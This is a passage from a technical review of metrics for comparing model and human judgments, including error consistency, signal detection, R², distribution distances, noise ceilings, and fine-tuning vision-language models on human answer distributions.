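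Computing chance agreement from the answer rates, as researchers ordinarily do with Cohen's kappa, removes the credit for sharing a preference for one answer but gives credit for accuracy. Two independent observers who each say Yes 80% of the time should agree on 68% of items, and if they do, they score zero. But if two observers are right 75% of the time, say Yes half the time and make independent errors, they agree on 62.5% of items. The agreement expected from their answer rates is 50%, so they score 0.25 only because both are often right.

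The table compares the versions on three pairs of observers. In each pair, the two observers' answers are independent within the set of towers that fall and within the set that stand.

| Two identical observers, half the towers fall | Agreement | Score, chance from accuracies | Score, chance from answer rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say Yes to 80% of towers at random | 0.680 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Say Yes to 75% of falling and 25% of standing towers | 0.625 | 0 | 0.25 |
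| Say Yes to 90% of falling and 40% of standing towers | 0.670 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The last pair is the most realistic because its members have both some skill and a habit of saying Yes. Neither version gives this pair a score of zero. Researchers can remove the effects of both skill and habit by calculating chance agreement separately for the towers that fall and those that stand. For the last pair, the chance agreement is 0.82 for towers that fall and 0.52 for those that stand. These average to 0.67, which equals the observed agreement, so the pair shows no agreement beyond chance.

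Researchers use both versions. *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed people and models the start of a video and asked whether two objects would touch. It computed kappa from the answers and found that more accurate models also had more human-like errors. Some of that relationship comes from accuracy alone. People were right 71% of the time. If people and models each said Yes half the time, a model with the same accuracy whose errors were independent of people's would have a kappa of 0.18, while one with 55% accuracy would have a kappa of 0.04.

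Bear and colleagues have better evidence from the videos that fooled most people, often because something unlikely happened after the clip stopped. Some of their models received the exact positions of the objects instead of the video and were about as accurate as people overall. But on the misleading videos, these models' predictions did not correlate with people's.

In the block-tower study, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues give the formula that calculates chance agreement from accuracies. That formula always gives zero when a model is compared with the correct answers, but they report positive scores for such comparisons. They probably calculated chance agreement from answer rates instead, at least for those scores.

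The problem matters for fine-tuning on human judgments because a model can easily learn how often people give each answer. If people say Yes to 80% of towers and only half fall, a copy of the model trained on their answers can learn to say Yes 80% of the time, while a copy trained on the correct answers learns to say it half the time. Even if neither copy had learned anything about individual towers, the one trained on people's answers would have an error consistency of 0.36 with people, and the other would have zero.

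Real models have strong habits of this kind. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tested LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older open model, on six sets of yes-or-no questions about images. On three of the sets, it answered Yes more than 90% of the time, though Yes was the right answer only about half the time.

Signal detection theory offers a standard way to separate habit from skill. It uses the hit rate H, the share of truly-yes items that get a Yes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of truly-no items that get one. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to models that judge whether two photographs show the same animal:

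d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the observer tells the two kinds of item apart. The criterion, c, measures the observer's tendency to favor one answer, with negative values for a preference for Yes. The observers who say Yes to 80% of towers at random have a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.84, so their guessing is easy to detect.

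How often a model says Yes also depends on the prompt. In tests on text, *Represented but misread* (2026) found that changing the order of the answer options moved language models' criterion (their bias toward one answer) by 0.78 on average, but their d′ (their ability to tell the items apart) by only 0.16. If a model can't tell the items apart at all, a shift of 0.78 could raise its rate of Yes answers from 50% to 78%. Its error consistency with a person who says Yes 80% of the time would then rise from zero to 0.34, even though it still couldn't tell the items apart. Interpreting an error consistency score for a yes-or-no task therefore requires the answer rates of both the model and the people.

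### How uncertain the score is

Error consistency depends on a fairly small number of informative items, and Klein and colleagues point out that many studies reported it without a margin of error. They estimate one with a bootstrap. From a test of 400 items, the researcher draws 400 at random with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then recomputes the score, including both observed and chance agreement, because both depend on which items were drawn. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval.

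Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true score of 0.5. Even with 400 items, the confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in the original Model-VS-Human results. For the person and the model in the tower example, a standard approximation gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.48 with 120 items, 0.22 to 0.41 with 400, and 0.25 to 0.37 with 1,000.

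Small samples can also bias the score downwards when accuracy is very high. In some of the redrawn samples, one observer will make no errors, and those samples score zero however similar the observers are.

Klein and colleagues then rechecked the Model-VS-Human ranking of 52 image classifiers. They confirmed its main conclusion that people are more consistent with one another than any model is with people. The order of the models was less certain, and every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. The redrawn rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 with the published one. Tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The ranking can therefore be used to distinguish good models from poor ones, but not to determine the order of models ranked next to each other.

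Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks vision models by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour, uses the same human data. Klein and colleagues didn't have the models' individual answers, so they simulated those answers with their copying model. A network trained to match images with captions stayed in first place, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

Two models may differ in how human-like they are even if their intervals overlap. When both models see the same items, the choice of items may raise both scores, and this shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Athreya and Malladi note that an interval for the difference would therefore be tighter than the separate intervals suggest. Klein and colleagues may have been too pessimistic about some of the differences between models.

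The choice of people also adds uncertainty to a model's score. In the silhouette data that Athreya and Malladi used, error consistency between pairs of people averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. A model that scores 0.5 with one person may score much lower with another. The average between people is the usual benchmark for a model's score and a simple form of noise ceiling.

Finally, models vary from run to run. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave six models the same images of tangled coloured paths three times and computed kappa between the runs. It was 0.96 for GLM-4.6V, 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.64 for Kimi-K3. A model that is only moderately consistent with itself will usually have a lower kappa with people too, even if its typical answer is human-like.

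### Planning a comparison

To match accuracies, researchers can start by choosing suitable items. Klein and colleagues suggest aiming for about 75% accuracy and staying below 90%, which leaves enough errors to compare. Researchers can make the towers harder or easier until people's accuracy is in that range. They can also compare the two fine-tuned copies at points in training where their accuracies are similar. If that isn't possible, they should report the highest attainable score beside each result.

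For yes-or-no tasks, readers need separate rates of Yes answers for the truly-yes and truly-no items, not just one overall rate. They can then calculate how much agreement skill and habit would produce together, and compare it with the observed agreement. Repeating the test with the answer options in the opposite order is also useful, because a large change in the score would mean that the model's habit is contributing to it.

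The confidence interval should allow for new items as well as new people. In the block-tower study, 100 people judged the same 120 test towers, and Schulze Buschoff and colleagues resampled the scores across people. Their intervals for agreement with people show how much the results might change with other participants, but not with other towers. The 12,000 human answers don't solve this, because they cover only 120 towers. Resampling only individual answers would also be wrong, since answers from one person tend to resemble each other. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole respondents, with all their answers. A bootstrap can resample both people and items in every repetition, and compute the difference between two models from the same draw.

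Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, but the number needed depends on the question. Before running an experiment, researchers can use their copying model to simulate it with the accuracies and score they expect. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models in 80% of experiments would take roughly 1,500 items if each scored near 0.3 and the two estimates varied independently. Testing both models on the same items will usually reduce that number.

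Athreya and Malladi scored each model against the share of people who were right on each item. This gave almost the same result as averaging the model's scores with individual people, with a largest difference of 0.013 across their 45 models. With this method, researchers can divide a large set of towers among many participants, as long as several people judge each one.

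## Scoring graded answers, spread and similarity

Error consistency only works when every answer can be marked right or wrong, so it can't score a rating of how much someone is to blame, or a choice of which of three objects is the odd one out. Researchers have other measures for such answers, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Average answers

The most common measure is model-human fit, or R². The researcher averages people's answers to each item i to get hᵢ, averages the model's answers to get mᵢ, and squares the correlation between the two across items:

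R² = [Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄)]² / [Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²]

Here m̄ and h̄ are the averages over all items. Suppose people's average ratings of three towers' chances of falling, on a scale from 0 to 100, are 20, 50 and 80, and a model's ratings are 5, 10 and 15. The model's ratings are all far too low, but R² is 1, its maximum, because they rise linearly with people's.

Real models misuse scales in this way. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) compared models' and people's ratings of how similar two rocks look, using 360 photographs and a scale from 1 to 9. GPT-4o gave more low ratings than people did. When the researchers told it to favour the middle of the scale, its ratings spread out but still correlated at 0.92 with the old ones, so a correlation with people's ratings would barely reveal the change. Average absolute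 error, the typical distance between the model's rating and people's, would show it.

A shared habit can also inflate scores on multiple-choice questions. Wu and colleagues treat each option of each question as a separate data point, pairing the share of runs in which the model chose it with the share of people who did. For example, people might say Yes 90% of the time to half the questions and 70% of the time to the rest. A model might do the same, but with its 90% questions unrelated to theirs. The correlation between the two sets of Yes rates would then be zero. With Yes and No as separate points, however, R² would be 0.81, because people and the model both say Yes much more often than No. For yes-or-no questions, it is safer to use the Yes rates alone.

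### The spread of answers

R² also doesn't measure how much people disagree. Suppose ten people rate a tower's chance of falling, and five answer 20 and five answer 80. A model that always answers 50 matches the human average exactly, though nobody gave that answer. If a second model answers 30 half the time and 90 the other half, its average is 10 points too high, but it reproduces the split.

Earth mover's distance is a better test here. It is the average distance that the model's answers would have to move along the scale to reproduce people's answers, divided by the length of the scale:

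EMD = 1/(b − a) × ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The scale runs from a to b, and F(x) and G(x) are the shares of people's and the model's answers at or below x. If there are equal numbers of answers, the researcher can sort both lists and average the gaps between matching entries. Each of the first model's answers has to move 30 points to match people's, so it scores 0.30. The second model scores 0.10. Even a model that spread its answers evenly over the whole scale would score 0.13, much better than the first model, which has the perfect average.

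For categories with no natural order, researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares the human distribution p and the model's distribution q with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common. If 70% of people say Yes and a model always does, the divergence is 0.17. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which here is 0.41. Wu and colleagues use both names for their score, so comparing it with other studies' numbers requires checking which version each used. Neither version suits a rating scale, because both treat every pair of options as equally different. If everyone answers 50, a model that always answers 51 gets the worst possible score, the same as one that always answers 100.

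Both measures compare one item at a time, so neither shows whether the model can distinguish between items. If the share of people who say Yes ranges from 40% to 60% across questions, a model that predicts 50% for all of them has a divergence below 0.01 on every question. R² would reveal that the model has learned nothing about which questions get more Yes answers.

As a result, the two kinds of measure can rank models differently. On CogGym's images, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much higher R² than Claude Opus 4.7 (0.58 against 0.45), but their divergence from people was the same, at 0.17. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a higher R² than Claude, at 0.52, but a slightly worse divergence of 0.18. The model with the best divergence, 0.15, had an R² of only about 0.3, which put it well down the R² ranking. The differences in divergence are small and may be partly chance, and Wu and colleagues used different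 prompts for the two scores.

### The probability of each person's answer

Averages and distributions require several answers to the same item. Negative log-likelihood needs only one, because it scores the probability that the model gave to each answer yₙ that a person actually gave to the input xₙ:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln P(yₙ | xₙ)

Human-judgment fine-tuning lowers this quantity directly on the training items, so it is the measure on which a gain should appear first.

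As in training, misplaced confidence worsens the score. If seven of ten people say a tower will fall, a model that gives Yes a probability of 0.70 scores 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 scores 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 for a model that gives it 0.50. If the researcher compares only each model's preferred answer with people's answers, the first two models both match 70% of people, because both favour Yes.

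A poor score can therefore mean that the model gives the highest probability to the wrong answers, or that it gives too much to the right ones. Binz and colleagues had to separate these explanations when they found that assistant training made language models worse at predicting participants' answers. If the training had only made the models more confident, their most likely answers would not have changed, and they would have predicted people's choices just as accurately. Accuracy fell too, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

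The raw number is also hard to interpret. The best model in that study scored 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for each human response. That would be very poor for yes-or-no questions but impressive for free word associations, and the data include both. Binz and colleagues also add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so longer responses usually score worse. To compare models across experiments, they computed an effect size within each experiment and averaged the results. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision training. These effects are small. Because all the experiments were in text, the last figure doesn't measure how vision training affects judgments about images.

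The models in this study receive each participant's whole session as input, including earlier responses, so a good score can come simply from predicting that someone who keeps pressing the same key will press it again. This helps predict a person's next response, but a model doing the task from the beginning would not have those earlier responses to use.

### Choosing the odd one out

People use rating scales differently, which makes ratings of similarity hard to compare. The odd-one-out task instead asks people to choose the object that least fits with the others. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) includes 4.70 million such choices, which 12,340 people made among photographs of 1,854 objects. The instructions didn't define what made an object odd.

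Picking the odd one out amounts to picking the most similar pair. Researchers often model the choice by giving each pair of objects a similarity s and turning the similarities into probabilities:

P(k is odd) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

If a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, a dog and a hammer 0.5, and a cat and a hammer 0.3, the hammer is the odd one out with a probability of 0.71. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches a person's. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 33.33%.

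This accuracy doesn't show why a model made its choice. One model may reject the hammer because it isn't alive and another because it is made of metal. They get the same score here, but could choose differently if a wooden chair replaced the hammer. Accuracy also doesn't show how close the choice was, since a model gets full credit whether it gave the human choice a probability of 0.40 or 0.99.

The prompt can also change which model looks most human-like, so a comparison between models is only meaningful for a stated prompt. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL before any further training. When the models had to answer immediately, the smallest was the most accurate (41.48%) and the largest was the least accurate (37.09%). When they reasoned first, the largest was the most accurate (55.38%).

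### Comparing representations

Representational similarity analysis applies the same idea to a model's internal states. For each item, the researcher records the list of numbers h that the model computes at a chosen point. The dissimilarity of two items is one minus the correlation between their lists:

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The researcher then builds a second table of dissimilarities from human data. E and colleagues used patterns of brain activity within small spheres of tissue, but similarity judgments also work. The final score is the rank correlation between the two tables, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities. Each pair of items counts once.

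One broad distinction can produce most of the rank correlation. Suppose a model and people compare ten animals and ten tools, and both judge any two items from the same category to be more alike than any animal and tool. The rank correlation will be about 0.75 even if their rankings are otherwise unrelated. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis within each category.

The score can also be too low. Sanders and colleagues point out that people and models may use the same dimensions but weight them differently. For example, four objects might cover every combination of two colours and two sizes. If people weight colour differences three times as heavily as size differences, and the model does the reverse, the rank correlation between their dissimilarities is only 0.5, even though both use the same two dimensions.

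To look for shared dimensions, Sanders and colleagues turned GPT-4o's similarity ratings of rocks into a map with eight dimensions, then rotated and stretched it to fit a human map. The two maps matched closely on lightness (a correlation of 0.93) but poorly on red-green hue (0.32). When the model's map had ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. The ratings did contain information about hue, but the smaller map had not separated it well. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra dimensions giving the map more freedom to fit the human one.

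### The highest score a model could reach

Since people disagree, even a perfect model can't match all their answers. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach. Researchers often mistakenly use the agreement between individuals as the noise ceiling.

Suppose each person gives the majority answer to a yes-or-no item with a probability of 0.8. Two people agree if both give the majority answer or both give the other one, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with each person 80% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. A model that varied its answers exactly as people do would agree only 68% of the time, so it would score lower on this measure than a model whose answers never vary.

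Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to support the claim in their title, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives a real example, in which four people and an automatic judge scored 168 images. Pairs of people gave the same score 57.6% of the time on average, while the judge matched the majority score 67.9% of the time. The judge's lead was much smaller in a fairer comparison with one person at a time, where its weighted kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, compared with an average of 0.53 between people. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6's errors on silhouettes could be more consistent with people's errors than people's are with each other's, without the model being more human-like than a person.

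For average answers, researchers usually estimate reliability by splitting the participants. They divide them into two random halves, average the answers to each item within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. They repeat this with many random splits, 100 in CogGym's case. Half the participants give noisier averages than all of them, so the correlation r between the halves is too low for the full group. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it:

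r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.80, the estimate for the full group is 1.60/1.80, or 0.89. Squaring it gives 0.79, the R² to expect when predicting the first group's averages from those of a second group of the same size. Wu and colleagues report this squared figure as human reliability.

A perfect model could score higher than a second group of people, for the same reason as in the yes-or-no example. The second group's averages contain sampling noise, while a perfect model would predict the averages of the whole population. The model's expected R² would be 0.89, the corrected correlation before squaring. The difference is small for CogGym's text experiments, where a reliability of 0.93 implies a ceiling of about 0.96. It is larger for noisy data. If the halves correlate at only 0.50, the squared corrected correlation is 0.44, but the ceiling is 0.67.

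This method needs several answers per item, so it would work on the block-tower study's test towers but not on its training towers. Sanders and colleagues also had too few answers to use it, with only one or two human ratings for most pairs of rocks. The models' correlations with human ratings were modest for individual pairs but strong after the team averaged the ratings for each pair of rock types.

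The ceiling also depends on whether the model is meant to predict people in general or one particular person. Hebart and colleagues showed the same 1,000 triplets to many different people and estimated a ceiling of 68.74%. When the same person saw a triplet again 16 to 20 trials later, the two choices matched 86.34% of the time. Some of this consistency may come from memory, but the gap suggests that people have stable individual views about which objects go together. Unlike a model that gives everyone the same answer, a model of one person might capture those views and exceed 68.74%.

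### Rescaling between chance and ceiling

Once researchers know the chance level and the ceiling, they can express a score as a share of the range between them:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

For odd-one-out accuracy, that range is 68.74 − 33.33 = 35.41 percentage points. E and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B, when it reasons before answering, scores 52.28% before training on human choices and 56.99% after, or 54% and 67% of the range. The gain of 4.71 points closes more than a quarter of the gap that remained before training. For comparison, a statistical model that Hebart and colleagues fitted directly to 4.1 million human choices reached 64.13%, or 87% of the range.

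A rescaled score is only as reliable as its ceiling. Hebart and colleagues' second set of triplets gave a ceiling of 67.67%, which would change the two shares only slightly, to 55% and 69%. If the aim were instead to predict each person's own choices, the ceiling would be roughly 86.34%, and the same accuracies would give shares of 36% and 45%. A study that reports a rescaled score should therefore also give the raw score, the chance level and the ceiling.

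The choice of measure depends on the question and on the human data available:

| Measure | Human data needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| R² between average answers | Several answers per item | Do the model's average answers rise and fall with people's from item to item? |
| Earth mover's distance | Many answers per item, on a scale | How far along the scale are the model's answers from people's, including their spread? |
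| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Many answers per item, in categories | Does the model choose each option as often as people do? |
| Negative log-likelihood | One answer per item | How probable did the model find the answers that individuals gave? |
| Odd-one-out accuracy | One choice per triplet | How often does the model pick the same odd item as a person? |
| Representational similarity analysis | Similarity judgments or brain activity for a shared set of items | Do the model's internal states treat the same items as alike as people do? |

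## Choosing the answers to train on and the model to start from

Before trying to raise any of these scores, researchers have to choose which answers to train on and which model to train. The block-tower experiment compared the simulator's answers with one person's answer per tower, but other options exist.

| Training label | What it costs | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Little, if a simulator supplies it | To be right, and so to agree with people where they are right |
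| One person's answer per item | One judgment per item | People's errors, and how divided they are over items that look alike |
| Majority answer | Several judgments per item | What most people say, but not how many disagree |
| Full spread of answers | Several judgments per item, ideally dozens | How divided people are over each item |
| Similarity choices | One judgment per triplet, but very many triplets | Which things people group together, even if no grouping is correct |
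| Answer with a written reason | More of each participant's time | What people say they based the answer on |

A single similarity choice is easy to collect, but the number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of objects. The 1,854 objects in THINGS-data form about 1.06 billion triplets, so even 4.70 million choices cover less than half a percent of them, and the model has to infer the rest.

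Written reasons contain information that labels miss. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) asked five people whether a sentence followed from a caption, contradicted it or did neither, and later asked them the same question about the photograph the caption described. The study then compared their reasons on items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. The reason had changed in 157 of the 391 cases where someone gave the same label both times and the reasons were clear enough to compare. Human reasons are expensive to collect, so some researchers have a language model write them, as in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026).

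Researchers can't save money by reusing people's answers about captions to train a model on photographs. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, the majority label differed between the caption and the photograph for 51% of the 225 items. They had picked items where earlier labels suggested a difference, so the usual rate is probably lower.

To train on data available only as published averages, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* took candidate answers from several language models and changed as few as needed to make the virtual respondents' statistics match the published ones. This preserves the reported averages and effects, but any other pattern in the answers comes from the language models.

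### Why one answer per item can be enough

Suppose a share p(y) of the population would give answer y to an item, and the model gives that answer a probability of q(y). A researcher asks one person at random and trains the model on the reply. The loss is −log q(y), so the expected loss, called the cross-entropy, is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on how divided people are, so training can't change it. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since log t is never greater than t − 1,

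−D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] ≤ 0

The divergence is therefore never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the model with the lowest expected loss reproduces the population's distribution of answers, even though each training example contains only one answer. When seven in ten people say a tower will fall, the lowest possible expected loss is the entropy, 0.61, and an overconfident model's extra loss is the divergence.

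Collecting more answers per item doesn't change this target. Seven examples labelled Yes and three labelled No have the same total loss as ten copies of one example labelled "70% Yes, 30% No". *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, a 2025 study of opinion surveys, found that training on the percentages did much better than training on the most common answer alone, and needed far fewer examples than copying each answer in proportion to its frequency.

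The derivation assumes that the respondents are a random sample of the population and that the model doesn't memorise their answers. With one answer per tower, a model could give every recorded answer a probability near 1, which would minimise the training loss but predict other people's answers badly. The model can learn the 70% only by generalising across similar-looking towers, about 70% of which received a Yes. Researchers can detect memorising by checking the loss on towers left out of training.

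For a fixed budget, training on 10,000 towers with one answer each is usually better than training on 1,000 towers with ten answers each. Ten answers about one tower reflect the peculiarities of that tower, so the model learns less from them about towers in general. Repeated answers are more useful in the test set, where researchers need to know how much people disagree about each item.

Evidence from text surveys mostly supports the derivation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four language models with LoRA on individual answers to three surveys. After about 3,000 examples, the variety of the models' answers was typically within 10% of the target in all 12 combinations of survey and model.

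*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) seems to contradict this. Training on the World Values Survey, one of the same three surveys, raised accuracy by 8.2 to 14.6 percentage points but made the models' answers less varied, and the most accurate model's answers had only half the spread of people's answers. The derivation doesn't apply to some of these runs, which trained on preferences between answers, but ordinary fine-tuning also reduced the spread. Even a perfectly fitted model will show too little variety if researchers take only its most probable answer for each respondent. The overall distance from the human distribution still fell in every run, so the models improved on balance.

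### How a model can be more accurate than the people it learned from

A model that samples its answers from the human distribution will be as accurate as the average person. It can be more accurate if it always chooses its most probable answer, because this works like a majority vote. If, for each tower, 63% of people are right, a model that learns this distribution and always chooses the likelier answer will be right every time.

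*Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model imitating a group of experts can't beat the best of them if it samples from exactly the same distribution of answers as the group. It also proves that the model can do so at a low temperature, which favours the most probable answers, if those answers are better than the best expert's. It is much easier for a model to beat the average person than the best expert.

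A majority vote gives the wrong answer on items where most people make the same mistake. The table shows two invented groups of people, and both groups are right 63% of the time.

| | Towers most people get right | Towers most people get wrong | Average person's accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly scattered errors | 80% of towers, 75% of people right | 20% of towers, 15% of people right | 63% | 80% |
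| Mostly shared errors | 60% of towers, 95% of people right | 40% of towers, 15% of people right | 63% | 60% |

A model that learned the first group's answers perfectly would be much more accurate than the group's members, but one that learned the second group's would be slightly less accurate than the average member. Average human accuracy therefore doesn't determine how accurate a model trained on human answers will be. If people distrust overhanging blocks even when the tower is stable, more data from the same population will only reinforce the model's mistake.

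### Training multimodal models on uncertainty and disagreement

Multimodal models could match the spread of human answers better. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 of these models without further training and found that they generally matched the spread less well for photographs than for captions.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering*, tried to use people's uncertainty in training. They used VQAv2 and VizWiz, two sets of questions about photographs. Ten people had answered each question and said whether they were confident ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), which the team converted to 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. Models fine-tuned the ordinary way, on only the most common answer to each question, learned most from questions people had answered confidently, and adding the most uncertain questions lowered their scores.

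Their method, HaDola, first fine-tunes a model on a random 5% of the data with human labels. In each later round, it takes another 1%, discards questions that look too uncertain or unusual, and has the model answer the rest. It then removes answers that would push the model's weights in a different direction from the human-labelled examples, and trains on what remains. The training loss is

L = CE + β D(R‖M) + λ [D(H‖M) − D(H‖R)]

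CE is the cross-entropy loss on the chosen answer, M is the model, R is a fixed copy of the model saved after the first step, and H is the human confidence data. The β term limits how far the model moves from that copy, and the λ term pulls the model towards human confidence.

With this loss, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 76.75 on VQAv2, compared with 72.37 with cross-entropy alone and the rest of the method unchanged. The gains for LLaVA 1.6 and on VizWiz were also about four points. The score multiplies ordinary accuracy by the average confidence of the people who gave that answer, so it already favours the kind of answer HaDola trains models to give. HaDola also beat ordinary fine-tuning with all the human labels for three general-purpose models, but not for BEiT3, which is specialised for visual question answering.

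The four-point gain is probably an overestimate. Lan and colleagues write that the choice of β and λ makes little difference, but their scores for five settings range from 68.43 to 76.75, and two are lower than the score with cross-entropy alone. They also appear to have chosen the best setting on the same validation questions they used for their main results.

HaDola's human distribution shows how confident people were in each answer, but not how many people gave it. If nine people confidently say "dog" and one confidently says "wolf", both answers get 0.99, so a model that matches these figures hasn't learned that nine out of ten said "dog".

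Image-quality ratings allow a more direct comparison of label types. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained the same multimodal model in two ways to rate photographs from "bad" to "excellent". One version learned a single word for each image, chosen by rounding the average human rating. Because the boundary between "fair" and "good" was 3.4, images with averages of 3.38 and 3.49 got different labels. The other learned a probability for each word, based on the mean and variance of the ratings, and had an extra loss for ranking pairs of images. Its predicted ratings were much closer to the human distribution. It also predicted average ratings better, though this gain was smaller, and most of it remained without the ranking loss.

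Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SHALA-LLM* that training on majority labels can make a model's match to the human distribution worse. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to write out a probability for each possible answer. On ChaosNLI, a text task with 100 human labels per item, training on majority labels raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, but the Jensen–Shannon distance from people's answers grew from 0.375 to 0.477. Training on the full distribution reduced the distance to 0.181 and raised accuracy to 77%. On a second task, recognising emotions from speech and a transcript, both kinds of training helped and the difference between them was small.

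In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test on ambiguous photographs with about 50 labels each. They trained a small classifier on features from a frozen vision model, so the runs differed only in the labels and the training settings chosen for them.

| Task | Distance from human answers, single label | Distance, full distribution | Accuracy or correlation, single label | Accuracy or correlation, full distribution |
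|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality (You and colleagues) | 0.415 | 0.014 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Text inference (*SHALA-LLM*) | 0.477 | 0.181 | 70% | 77% |
| Emotion in speech and text (*SHALA-LLM*) | 0.580 | 0.544 | 49% | 50% |
| Ambiguous photographs (Singh and colleagues) | 0.596 | 0.406 | 79% | 78% |

The distances come from different formulas, so they can be compared only within a row. In every row, the single label was a majority vote or a rounded average. These results therefore show that combining people's answers into one label discards useful information, but not that each item needs many answers. According to the derivation, training on the individual answers would also have taught the model the distribution.

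Lan and colleagues drop the most uncertain items, while *SHALA-LLM* is designed to give contested items more weight. These approaches only partly conflict, because people can disagree while each is confident. For example, people may be confident in different readings of an ambiguous sentence, whereas a blurred photograph may make everyone unsure. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, average confidence was still about 4.7 out of 6 when five people split three to two, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous. Dropping contested items would also be a poor choice for behavioural alignment, since those items show how people are divided.

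The extra weight also probably explains little of *SHALA-LLM*'s result. The method multiplies the reward for every attempt at an item by the same number, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. In the published formula, the weight therefore almost cancels out, except on items where people agree completely or almost completely. Training on the distribution without the weight already reduced the distance to 0.192.

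### Starting from a base model or an assistant

Most multimodal models that researchers fine-tune have already been trained to be useful assistants. In May 2026, Binz and colleagues built Psych-201 to measure how such training affects how closely models match people. It is a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments, contributed by researchers who answered a public call. It contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, 3.5 times as many as the earlier Psych-101. The team reserved 10% of participants in each dataset, up to 100, for testing.

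They compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with later versions from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The instruction-tuned, reasoning and vision versions were all slightly worse than the base models at predicting people's responses in these text-only experiments, with average effect sizes between 0.07 and 0.14. The decline was largest on tasks about language and reasoning.

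Newer Qwen base models predicted people better than older ones, but the average loss from instruction tuning also grew:

| Qwen generation | Average loss from instruction tuning (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Lower randomness can't be the only cause, since the tuned models' most likely answers also matched people's choices less often. But it could account for much of the loss. Researchers could test this by adjusting each model's temperature to fit a separate set of human answers, then measuring how much of the loss remains.

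Prompting the models with a participant's age, nationality, education or questionnaire answers didn't solve the problem, because it changed their predictions very little (effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02).

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, instruction tuning also removed about half the spread in the answers of Tulu, an open language model, and improved accuracy by less than one point. Fine-tuning on survey answers then improved accuracy but didn't restore the spread.

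These results favour starting from a base model to predict the next response in a transcript, but the choice is less clear for answering a question from instructions alone. Centaur, which was trained on human answers from a base model, predicted people better on new Psych-201 tasks, but it matched people less well on CogGym than the ordinary assistant version of Llama did. A direct test would train a base model and its assistant version on the same human answers, then compare them on both kinds of task.

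### Keeping the model's other abilities

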